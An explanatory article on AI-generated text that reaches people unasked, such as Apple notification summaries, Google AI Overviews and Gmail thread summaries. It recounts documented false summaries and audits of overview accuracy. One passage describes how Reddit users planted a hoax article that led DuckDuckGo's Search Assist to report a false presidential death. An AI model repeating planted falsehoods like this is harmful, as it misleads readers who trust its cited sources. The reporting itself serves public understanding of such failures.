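# Oversight of AI output that users did not ask for

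## What unprompted AI output is and how it differs from a chat answer

Unprompted AI output is AI-generated text that reaches a person who did not ask an AI system for it. For example, a phone may condense a dozen group chat messages into one line on the lock screen, a search engine may put a written answer above its links, and an email program may put a summary on top of a long thread. Requested output, such as a chatbot's reply, answers a question or instruction that the person gave to an AI system. Unprompted output is also called ambient output, though makers of "ambient" medical scribes, which draft notes from a consultation for a clinician to review, use the word in another sense.

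Unprompted AI output may well reach more people than chatbots do, though discussions of AI error tend to focus on someone typing to a chatbot and waiting for a reply. Google reported in July 2025 that its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers on some of its search results pages, had more than 2 billion users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) calls them by far the most widely and passively encountered form of generative AI. People choose to open a chatbot, whereas Google inserts the overviews into the ordinary search page, and the paper suggests that many readers may not realize a machine wrote what they are reading. This last point is a conjecture that the paper did not measure, but it would be hard to suppose the same of someone who has just opened ChatGPT.

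### Where it appears

A notification summary is a short AI-written version of one or more alerts or messages, which a device displays in place of the originals. Apple offers these summaries as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers. Apple tells Mac users that they can scan the summaries for key details and more easily understand long or stacked notifications "at a glance". A companion setting, Reduce Interruptions, uses software to identify notifications that might need immediate attention and silences the rest.

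AI Overviews usually appear above the links. Google selects automatically which searches get one and does not publish the criteria, so outsiders have to measure the activation rate (the share of searches that show an overview) by experiment. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries through Google from a single location in the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Trending queries are not a random sample of searches, so the rate for ordinary searches could be higher or lower.

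Email contains several kinds of unprompted AI output. Gmail places AI summaries at the top of long threads and displays cards with travel, package and order details above the messages they come from. It also suggests words while a person is typing (Smart Compose) and short ready-made answers (Smart Reply). These writing suggestions differ from the summaries and cards because the person sends the resulting text to somebody else, who did not ask for AI text either and has no way of knowing that it is there. Gmail's "Help me write" tool drafts an email from an instruction, so its drafts are requested output even though they appear in the same window.

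On shopping sites, a review digest summarizes many customers' opinions of a product in a short paragraph on the product page. The shopper came for the product and perhaps the reviews, and didn't ask for the digest or the star rating beside it.

In a daily briefing, an assistant goes through a person's mail, calendar or news and delivers a digest. Google's AI Inbox, which uses Gemini models to help people skim their email, is close to this. In October 2026, Google began extending it from personal accounts to work accounts for English-speaking users in the United States (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*).

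A briefing at least keeps to a timetable. A proactive assistant, meaning an AI system that decides for itself when to offer information or help, does not. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, built a research system of this type as an alternative to what they call the "you ask, I answer" mode. It reads a continuous stream of text from the user's surroundings, such as a meeting or a video. For each new fragment, a model picks one of three actions:

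- stay silent and wait for the next fragment;
- help at once, using only the recent context, for instance by explaining a term;
- look up what the system has stored about the user, and then either help or stay silent after all.

Xie and colleagues write the goal as the value of the help minus a weighted penalty for intrusion, summed over time. Help counts as intrusive if it is unnecessary, badly timed or off the mark. A chatbot never has to choose whether to speak, because it responds when the user asks a question. When a system does have to choose, someone must also set its display threshold, which is how likely it must be to be right before it displays anything.

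### What is on by default in late 2026

AI Overviews are a core feature of Google Search that users cannot turn off, according to Google's undated help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. After running a search, a user can select the "Web" filter, which leaves only text links. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*, still found no way to turn them off in October. She recommends adding "-ai" to each search or setting the Chrome browser to open the Web filter every time, though with that setting she lost the calculator in the search bar. Google has posted a notice that it is revising its search settings, so this may change.

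In an openly hostile article, *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, Tangermann (2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that schools which ban Google's AI would also lose its search engine. Google replied that overviews for schools would lead pupils through problems step by step, which changes what the overviews contain but does not give schools the option of search without them.

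Whether Gmail summarizes threads by default depends on the account and probably on the country. On November 10, 2026, Google (2026) began extending thread summaries to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for employers and schools. The summaries are "ON by default", and both users and administrators can disable them. However, they appear only for people who have Gmail's "smart features" enabled. *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail* (Jackson, 2026) reports that this setting is on by default in the United States and off by default in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland. Jackson writes a campaigning privacy newsletter, which is weaker evidence than an announcement by Google.

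Users who turn off Gmail's AI summaries lose other features too. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, at first thought she could ignore Gemini, then found that it summarized her emails whether she asked or not. The setting that stops it also removes Smart Compose, Smart Reply, the travel and package cards, and the sorting of mail into tabs, which is much older than Gemini. In June, Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, had complained that refusing Gemini in Gmail meant losing it in Google's documents and spreadsheets as well. Ellis describes a separate setting for Gmail, Chat and Meet, so users may lose less than Hawkins thought, but they still can't turn off the summaries alone. Someone may leave them on only to see when a parcel will arrive, and it would be a mistake to count that person as having asked for the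 summaries.

Apple's default for notification summaries is harder to determine. Users can turn the summaries on or off for all apps or for individual ones. In January 2025 Apple withdrew them for news apps after they had misreported headlines, and it restored them in test versions of iOS 26, the 2025 iPhone software. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), a pop-up let users opt in or out by category of app. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reports instead that summaries come on automatically for every app, apparently including news apps, once the owner turns on Apple Intelligence. Both accounts could be right if the pop-up only let users change a setting that was already on. Neither establishes the default in iOS 27, the current version.

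### One news alert, two routes

Suppose a newspaper sends its readers this alert: "Minister denies she will resign over rail contract." A reader's phone merges it with two other alerts from the same app, and the lock screen displays a line that begins "Minister to resign over rail contract". Now suppose the same reader had heard a rumor about the minister and asked an assistant whether she was resigning. On a recent iPhone, that could be Siri AI, a conversational assistant in beta. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, it can take account of what is on the screen and keeps its conversations in a dedicated app.

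On the lock screen, the newspaper sent a message and the phone's software rewrote it on the way, without the reader doing anything. In the chat, the reader asked a question, so they can notice if the assistant answers about a different minister. They can't check a notification summary this way, because they had no question to compare it with.

The phone's owner expects a shorter version of the newspaper's headline and trusts it as much as they trust the newspaper, while the person in the chat expects an answer written by an AI system and has probably heard that such answers can be wrong.

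Under iOS 26, Apple italicizes news summaries and labels them as its own, and tapping a summary shows the original alerts. Until the reader taps, the newspaper's own words are hidden. A chat answer may or may not include links. If it has none, the reader can ask for the source, though the assistant may get that wrong too.

The lock screen gives its reader no way to ask a follow-up question. The phone's owner can open the originals or report a concern to Apple, but reporting it does not clear up the question about the minister. In the chat, the reader can write "are you sure?" or "what exactly did she say?" This gives the reader more chances to notice a mistake, but it doesn't make the chat answer more accurate. An assistant could make the same mistake about the minister and then defend it.

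### A difference of degree

Real cases fall between these two routes. A person who searches Google has asked for results, not a generated answer. Yet searches that closely resemble a chat prompt tend to bring up an overview. Xu and colleagues found one for 64.7% of queries in the form of a question, against 9.5% of the others. People who type a question do want it answered, but they are using a service that used to return a list of sources, and Google offers no off switch for overviews, so those who don't want them have to find a way around them. A single page can also lead to both kinds of output. The overview is unprompted, but a box below it takes follow-up questions and opens Google's chat service with the context of the search carried over, so the user has requested the next answer.

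The distinction between requested and unrequested output also blurs over time. A person requests a scheduled briefing once, and it then keeps arriving without further requests. Similarly, iOS 27 can alert a user whenever a web page changes, for example when a price drops, after a single request. A reader who remembers the purpose of a briefing on the first morning may see it as just another notification by the fortieth.

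Agreeing to a feature is an even weaker form of request. Someone who accepts notification summaries on a setup screen has consented to a kind of text without knowing which messages the phone will condense or what it will leave out. So a summary can be both opt-in and unprompted. How unprompted a text is depends on how closely it matches what the person asked for and how long ago they asked.

### What it takes for a human to check

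Arguments that an AI product is safe enough to release often assume that a human checks the output. This assumption is appealing because developers cannot remove every error from a language model, and a person who reads the output before acting on it is a last filter that costs the company nothing. Google openly relies on it. Its help page on AI Overviews warns that they "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to check important information in more than one place, follow the links, and ask several versions of the question. Apple did much the same in the iOS 26 test version. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes the bright red warning for people who enabled news summaries: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

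The protection this gives depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that a reader notices an error before believing it or acting on it. The reader needs attention, a reason to doubt, access to the source, and time before acting. If any of these is missing, the check usually fails, so it can be unlikely to work even when each condition is likely to be met. For example, if each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). These numbers are invented, and the real conditions are not independent, since a reader who doubts also looks harder.

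Notification summaries are meant to save attention. iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac* describes always tapping through to the original messages because most of the summaries were inaccurate. Summaries save no attention for a reader who checks every one, so it is sensible for that reader to turn the feature off. The people who keep it on are then probably those who check less.

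Readers can sometimes tell that a summary is wrong from what they already know, as when it gets a family member's plans obviously wrong. But a false "Minister to resign" looks like any other headline, so they may have no reason to doubt it. Labels and italics help a little, but Apple's red warning appeared during setup, perhaps months before the user saw an error.

Access to the source is the condition that current products meet best, since overviews include links and users can open the original alerts with a tap. But users who have access to a source don't necessarily open it. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 38%. Omissions are also harder to check than false statements, because the reader has to read the whole thread to learn that the summary left something out.

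The condition that users have time before acting can be hard to meet with notification summaries. Few people do anything drastic because of what they see on a lock screen, but the usual response to a summary is to decide that the message can wait, which takes about as long as glancing at it. With Reduce Interruptions, the user may not even glance at the notification. Apple's example of a notification that should get through is a text about an early pickup from daycare. If the software misjudges that text, and the parent has not put the sender on the list of those it must always let through, the phone stays quiet and the parent has nothing to check.

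## Case reports: false notifications and withdrawn features

Apple's notification summaries have produced the best-documented errors in unprompted output, partly because the false summaries appeared under the names of news organizations, whose reporters and press offices could complain publicly. The feature, released with iOS 18.1 in 2024, shortens each waiting alert from an app to a phrase and joins the phrases into a single line.

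### Four false headlines

On November 21, 2024, an iPhone combined three *New York Times* alerts into a summary that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, but he had not been arrested. The summary left out the word "warrant". Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative website ProPublica, pointed out the mistake on the social network Bluesky. The case rests on his screenshot, and according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the BBC could not verify it independently and the *New York Times* declined to comment.

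Three weeks later, in the week Apple launched the feature in the United Kingdom, a summary of BBC News alerts included the phrase "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the healthcare executive Brian Thompson, was in a Pennsylvania prison and had not shot himself. The BBC's report on the error does not give the wording of the original alert, so any explanation is a guess. The alert may have mentioned Mangione and a shooting, and the model may have mistaken the suspect for the victim. The rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate, which gave readers who recognized those stories more reason to believe the false one. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

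Two more errors followed on Friday, January 3, 2025. A summary of BBC News alerts wrongly reported that Luke Littler had won the PDC World Championship, a darts tournament. Littler had won his semi-final the night before, and the final did not start until that evening. Within hours, a summary of BBC Sport alerts read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and according to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the original story appears to have been about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player, and how his openness about his sexuality affected the sport. The Littler summary omitted which round he had won. In the Nadal summary, the model attached the story to the wrong man and, if the alert did not mention Nadal, added the name itself.

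The BBC Sport summary also included the correct news that Littler would play Michael van Gerwen in the final. Someone with both BBC apps could therefore have received the false result and the correct fixture on the same phone.

People also lose details when they shorten text. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* reported that the false darts result appeared before the tournament had begun, when only the final was left. But headlines are especially risky to shorten because an editor has already cut every unnecessary word. A long article repeats its main point, so a summary can drop most of the words and still be right, but dropping "warrant" from a headline about an arrest warrant can make it report an arrest. The A.V. Club's *Apple Intelligence will stop summarizing news notifications (for now)* doubted that software could improve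 on a journalist's headline.

### Why the publisher could not fix the text

After a news organization approves and sends an alert, the recipient's phone rewrites it as a summary. The programmer Simon Willison believed that a fairly small Apple language model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), writes these summaries on the device. If so, the summary never passes through the publisher's systems, and an editor learns of a mistake only if somebody sends in a screenshot.

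There is also no single text to correct. BBC News thinks most people's summaries are probably unique, because each phone combines whichever alerts are waiting, and BBC Sport app users follow different sports. Two people who received the same alert about Littler may have seen different summaries of it, one right and one wrong.

The summary appeared beside the BBC's logo. According to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*, the only sign of AI involvement at first was a small icon of an arrow and two lines of text. A reader who didn't know the icon would naturally blame the BBC for the mistake. The BBC was reporting on its own dispute and had an interest in making Apple look careless, but it published the screenshots, and Apple did not dispute them.

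Willison (2024) concludes in the blog post *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* that leaving headline summaries to a language model without human review is irresponsible. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research center, similarly told the BBC that companies had no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee that a model would never make things up. However, human review is hardly possible for this product. No editor can read millions of different summaries before they appear on people's phones, and Apple would have to collect private notifications even to try. In practice, requiring human review would mean that Apple stopped summarizing headlines, as the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked it to do in December 2024.

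### Apple's remedies

Apple did not answer the BBC's December complaint until January, after the Littler and Nadal errors. It then promised a software update "in the coming weeks" to make clearer when text was an Apple Intelligence summary, and encouraged users to report summaries they found unexpected. It had no plans to suspend the feature, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*.

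The promise satisfied few critics. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders said that clearer marking "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to work out for themselves whether the news was true. This objection is strong because a label gives readers a reason to doubt every summary equally and doesn't help them find the false one. Britain's National Union of Journalists also wanted the feature removed. More errors then came to light. Vibe 107.6's *Apple suspends AI-generated news summaries after criticism over misleading notifications* lists Sky News and the *Daily Telegraph* among the affected publishers and mentions a summary suggesting that Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had changed his mind on inheritance tax. Geoffrey Fowler, the *Washington Post*'s technology columnist, later reported a faulty summary of the paper's alerts.

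On January 16, 2025, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, eight weeks after the Netanyahu summary, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint and 13 days after the Littler and Nadal errors. The suspension first reached only developers, through a test version of iOS 18.3. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reported that other users would get it later. People read news within minutes, so the suspension came far too late to help anyone who had seen the false summaries. The press reports mention no correction sent to those readers, and if each phone wrote its own summaries, Apple may not have known who they were.

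iOS 18.3 also changed the summaries that remained. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) describes italic type, a warning in the settings that the feature was in beta and could make errors, and a way to turn off summaries for an app directly from the lock screen. Apple kept summarizing private messages, although these had gone wrong as well. In one case that heise online describes, a message about a hard hike became an apparent suicide. A summary like this could frighten a relative far more than a wrong darts result. Apple removed the summaries that publishers had complained about, and there is no public evidence that these were wrong more often than the ones it kept.

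### The return in iOS 26, and where it stands now

News summaries returned in July 2025 in the fourth test version of iOS 26 and became available to all users with a suitable phone in September. The setup screen now divided apps into three groups: news and entertainment, communication and social, and everything else. Only the first group carried the red setup warning, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. iDownloadBlog noted that Apple also said in the small print that the feature "will occasionally make mistakes".

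Apple also made two changes to the notifications themselves. 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* reports that the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" appeared under each summary from a news app, but not under summaries from other apps. The first time a phone summarized a group of alerts from a news app, it also displayed two buttons, "Turn Off" and "Continue". The buttons did not reappear after the user pressed one, but the label stayed.

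With these changes, a reader of the Mangione summary would have seen that Apple's software had written it, and would have been less likely to blame the BBC. But the changes do little to make the summaries more accurate. Apple apparently worked on accuracy too, though 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* remarked in October 2025 that the company had not said much about what was different. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* points out that a reader who wants to be certain still has to read the original.

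The feature continues in iOS 27, which has newer models, and Apple's current user guide makes no exception for news apps. Lane (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, calls the new models a real step up and the summaries "genuinely capable". Lane writes for Courier, a company that sells notification software, and this opinion is weaker evidence than systematic tests such as those the research group AI Forensics ran on Apple's model. The summaries have quite plausibly improved, since language models in general have improved a great deal since 2024, but Apple has published no error rate that would show by how much.

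### A video recap that nobody seems to have watched

Amazon had a much easier text to check. In late 2025, its Prime Video service tested AI-made video recaps, which summarize a series' earlier seasons with narration, clips and music. *Amazon Prime Video Quietly Removes AI-Generated Video Recaps* (Cord Cutters News) reports that a recap was meant to appear automatically on a show's page when a viewer opened a later season. The test covered a handful of series, including *Fallout*, set after a nuclear war.

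The *Fallout* recap placed the show's flashbacks in the 1950s, but they take place in 2077. The series gives its future the look of 1950s America, which may have misled the model. The recap also misrepresented the ending of the final episode. According to the technology site Thurrott, the narration had the character Cooper Howard offer the heroine a choice to "die or join him".

Amazon took the video down on Friday, December 12, after fans noticed the errors and five days before the second season started, as TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI 'Fallout' Recap Back in the Vault* reported. It is less clear how long the errors had been public. Gizmodo wrote that fans had spotted the recap the day before Amazon removed it, but Thurrott quotes a viewer who had complained about it on November 24. If the earlier date is right, the video stayed up for more than two weeks after the first complaint,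 and Amazon removed it within about a day of it getting wider attention.

Every viewer saw the same video, so one employee who knew the series could have checked it for everybody. Tangermann's *Amazon Deletes AI-Generated Recap of "Fallout" Season 1* quotes the complaint that a single person watching it from start to finish would have realized it was wrong. There were only a few recaps, all of well-known shows, so the usual excuse that there is too much output for people to review does not apply. The harm was slight, and the case matters mainly because checking the video would have taken so little work.

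### Health answers that Google removed phrase by phrase

Google's AI Overviews fall between these two products because many people may see a similar answer but reach it through many different searches. In January 2026, Google removed overviews for some health searches after a *Guardian* investigation.

The best-known example concerned liver blood tests. People who searched for the normal range got numbers that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). A patient could compare a test result with those numbers and wrongly conclude that it was healthy. Experts told the newspaper that this was "dangerous" and "alarming" (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). Such an answer can mislead even if every number is correct, because it omits the context needed to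 interpret them.

Google removed the AI Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. The *Guardian* at first still got overviews when it tried variations such as "lft reference range". IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google told the newspaper it does not comment on individual removals but acts when overviews lack context or fall short of its policies. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) stresses that Google removed overviews only for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole.

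Removing overviews for particular search phrases quickly stops an error that a journalist has found, but it protects patients poorly, because they word the same question in dozens of ways and may ask about any of hundreds of tests. Google's caution is arguably reasonable, since removing every health overview would also remove the correct ones. But the company relied on a newspaper to find the faulty answers, and a newspaper can only try a small number of searches.

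### A false story with a source

In the cases so far, the source material was apparently sound and the AI system distorted it or left something out. In June 2026, however, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist repeated a story that was already false. Search Assist places a short generated answer on the search results page. According to DuckDuckGo, it scans the web for relevant content, writes an answer from what it finds, and links to one or two sources. eWeek's *Google AI Recommends DuckDuckGo to Users Avoiding AI Search* reports that users can set it to appear often, sometimes, on demand or never. Anyone who has not restricted it can therefore get answers they did not ask for.

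An answer from DuckDuckGo's Search Assist falsely stated that US President Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 and that Vice President JD Vance had also died of it. Members of a Reddit forum had invented the story to mislead AI systems, and a website had published it as a news report. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of reported AI failures, records that Search Assist cited this article together with an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. The company fixed the result and planned further updates.

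*DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the answer to "hallucination", the usual term for a model making things up. This is misleading, because the model invented very little and was summarizing a false article it had found. The entry's text is marked as AI-generated.

A reader who suspected the Netanyahu summary could open the original alert and see the mistake at once, but the first link under the rabies answer led to an article that confirmed the false claim. The ABC News link would have helped more, because the report there had nothing to do with the claim, but the trusted name probably made the answer look better supported to anyone who did not click. The rabies answer was false but faithful to the first article, so a test that only compared the two would have passed it.

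The screenshot that circulated showed a search for when Trump had died of rabies. Whoever typed it had very likely heard about the hoax and wanted to see whether the system would repeat it. It is unclear how many people, if any, saw the answer without looking for it.

### Why counting cases does not give an error rate

An error becomes a case only if a reader notices it, somebody publishes it and others then report it. The number of cases therefore depends on the number of summaries people receive, multiplied by the share that are wrong, the share of errors that readers notice, and the share of noticed errors that somebody publishes.

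The number of news stories about wrong summaries can't show how common the errors are. As an invented example, suppose a company displays 10 million summaries and 1% of them are wrong, which makes 100,000 errors. If readers notice one error in 100 and publish one in 100 of those, the public hears of ten. If 5% are wrong but readers notice only one error in 500, there are five times as many errors and the public still hears of ten.

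Reports of improvement also depend on people noticing errors. A month after news summaries returned in iOS 26, 9to5Mac's writer had found no reports of new controversies, even though many more people owned a suitable phone. The writer had seen about one inaccurate summary a week under iOS 18 and could not recall any since the return. This is some evidence of improvement, and the personal comparison is stronger than the lack of reports because the same person used the same feature before and after. But the writer could have missed errors, especially if they had become more believable, and journalists may have lost interest in a story they had already covered.

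The people who caught these errors knew more about the subject than the average recipient of a summary, or looked much harder. Schwencke and Fowler are journalists, the *Fallout* viewers were fans who knew the plot, and the *Guardian* consulted medical experts. The cases show that informed people can catch these errors, but not that an ordinary reader glancing at a lock screen would.

Published cases also favor errors that are famous, strange or funny, such as "Netanyahu arrested," which is easy to disprove and makes a good screenshot. They are less likely to include a summary that moves a dentist's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday or omits the only important sentence in a long message. One commenter on MacRumors' report had caught summaries leaving critical information out of text messages, but that person did not trust the feature and was reading the messages anyway.

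Apple is in a better position to estimate the error rate because users can report faulty summaries from their phones, but it has not disclosed how many reports it has received. That number would also leave out errors that nobody noticed. To estimate how many of those there are, someone has to compare a sample of summaries that nobody reported with their sources.

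## Audits: how often unprompted output is wrong

An audit takes a sample of outputs without selecting for errors, checks each one against its sources or a known answer, and estimates the error rate from the share that fail. Google's AI Overviews are the easiest kind of unprompted output to audit, because anyone can run a search and open the pages the overview cites. Notification summaries are much harder to audit, because the originals are private messages on other people's phones.

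### Splitting an answer into claims

Xu and colleagues ran one of the most detailed public audits of AI Overviews. Every day for 40 days, their software collected trending searches in 19 categories and entered them into Google in a fresh browser, so search history could not affect the results. It saved the full text of the 7,583 overviews that appeared and downloaded the pages they cited, typically eight per overview.

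A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each overview into single-fact claims. For example, an overview about the 2026 American football draft yielded 13 claims, including that the draft would take place in Pittsburgh and that the first round would start at 8 p.m. on April 23. The model compared each claim with the text of all the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
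|---|---|---|
| Clear | The cited pages directly support the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | They support it, but in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | They conflict with each other about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | They contradict it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | They do not mention it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that were unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of all claims, and the remaining 7.0% did not appear in the retrieved text. One overview, for instance, described the crewed mission Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its own source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

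The overviews averaged about 1.4 unsupported claims each, but these were unevenly spread. Every claim had support in 42% of the overviews, while more than half of the claims lacked support in almost 3% of them.

### Unsupported and false are different things

An unsupported claim can be true. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on the website AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but the site may still have had tickets.

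A claim can also be false when its cited source supports it. DuckDuckGo's answer about Trump and rabies, for example, matched the hoax article it cited. The podcast host Thomas Germain produced a similar error on purpose by publishing a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship, with himself in first place. A day later, Google's answer ranked him first among tech journalists who eat hot dogs competitively.

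An audit of support measures whether readers could confirm an answer by following its links. It measures truth only indirectly, because a cited page that contradicts a claim may itself be wrong.

Better sources would probably not solve the problem. Sites cited in overviews scored higher on average than the rest of the first page of results, at 0.73 against 0.61 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1. However, Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims. This makes sense because a model can add unsupported details when summarizing an excellent page as easily as when summarizing a poor one.

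### How far to trust the 11%

Using one language model to check another is a weakness, so two people repeated parts of the work by hand. In 100 overviews, they judged only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims to be faulty, but found that the model had skipped 273 facts, about one in six. Nobody knows whether the skipped facts had more or less support than the extracted ones. The two people also checked 100 labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98, including all 20 that marked a claim as unsupported. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A model that is right 90% of the time would still get all 20 right about one time in eight.

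A bigger problem is that the 11% includes claims that probably had support. The software did not read social media or video pages, which made up about 14% of the citations. According to Xu and colleagues, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3% if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them. That figure is too low under the paper's own definitions, because if one cited page contradicts a claim and a Facebook post supports it, the label changes from "incorrect" to "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. If the unread pages supported only the claims labeled "omitted", the share would be about 6.7%.

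Live information also inflated the count of unsupported claims. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because many of the searches were about the weather. By the time the software read the cited weather pages, the temperatures on them had changed, so an accurate overview could look wrong.

For this set of searches, the true share of unsupported claims is therefore probably between 5% and 11%. Support was highest in health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%). This is encouraging because mistakes on these topics can be serious, although the health figure is based on only 74 overviews.

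### More correct answers with less support

At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI overviews using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test language models. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's most complex overviews used Gemini 2, and repeated them in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The newspaper's article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of answers were correct in the first round and 91% in the second.

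Some of the remaining errors are hard to excuse. Google was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organization's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The 91% can include overviews with errors elsewhere, because Oumi graded only the answer to the question. An overview that gave the right year and a false detail counted as correct.

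Oumi also tested whether the links supported the answers. According to the article, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, the company's own account, that this comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could retrieve both the overview and its sources in both rounds, far fewer than the 4,326 searches. The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to about 60%.

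A change of that size is unlikely to be chance, even with 158 questions. But these questions may not be typical, since Oumi kept only overviews whose links all pointed to a specific passage that its software could find. For February alone it could assess 1,609 overviews:

- 39% were correct and fully supported;
- 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim;
- 9% gave the wrong answer.

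The 91% in the newspaper matches this smaller group, so Oumi may have graded far fewer than 4,326 answers in that round.

If the change is real, it matters for oversight because readers who followed the links had less chance of confirming a right answer or catching a wrong one, even though Google's answers were wrong less often. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

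### Why two audits of support disagree

Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in the audit by Xu and colleagues. Some of the gap probably comes from the questions. Oumi used SimpleQA questions, which are about obscure facts, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are mostly about things that many websites are covering that day.

The rest of the difference between the audits may come from what each counted as the source. Xu and colleagues compared claims with the full text of every cited page, whereas Oumi used only the passage that each link pointed to. A fact found elsewhere on the page would therefore count as support in Xu's audit but not in Oumi's. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may draw on text outside the linked passage. Oumi's number is closer to what a reader would find by clicking a link and reading the highlighted sentence, while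 Xu's is closer to what a reader would find by reading all eight pages, which very few people would do for a search result.

### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the *New York Times* that the Oumi study had "serious holes". He said SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for.

The objection about errors in the answer key probably makes little difference. Google prefers a version with about a quarter of the questions, whose answers it has checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. An error in the answer key could still cause a correct overview to be counted as wrong, and at a 9% error rate a few such cases matter.

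The objection about what people search for is much stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. This makes the test harder than ordinary searches, so the 9% is best read as the error rate on difficult trivia. The rate for everyday questions could well be lower.

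The Decoder also raises the problem of AI systems grading each other. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge correctness and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge support. People checked samples by hand, and Oumi's model made almost no mistakes in a sample of 25 accurate overviews. But that sample is small, and Oumi sells tools for building such models, so it benefits if they look necessary.

In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone. Google says that overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results, which is plausible, but the tests do not establish how often overviews are wrong. An error rate for overviews on a random sample of real searches would be much more useful, and Google is best placed to produce one.

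The Oumi and Xu figures date from February to April 2026, and Google replaces its models often. A later assessment by the children's media group Common Sense does not provide a new error rate, but it found in July that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat version of search, gave correct and incorrect answers with similar confidence. They also treated forums and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). If confidence does not vary with accuracy, readers can't use an answer's tone to decide whether to check it.

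### Two answers on the same page

Auditors can also look for answers that contradict each other, which requires no answer key. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, using 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy. Google often shows a featured snippet, a passage copied from one website, on the same page as an AI Overview. Both appeared for 322 of the questions, and people rather than language models compared them.

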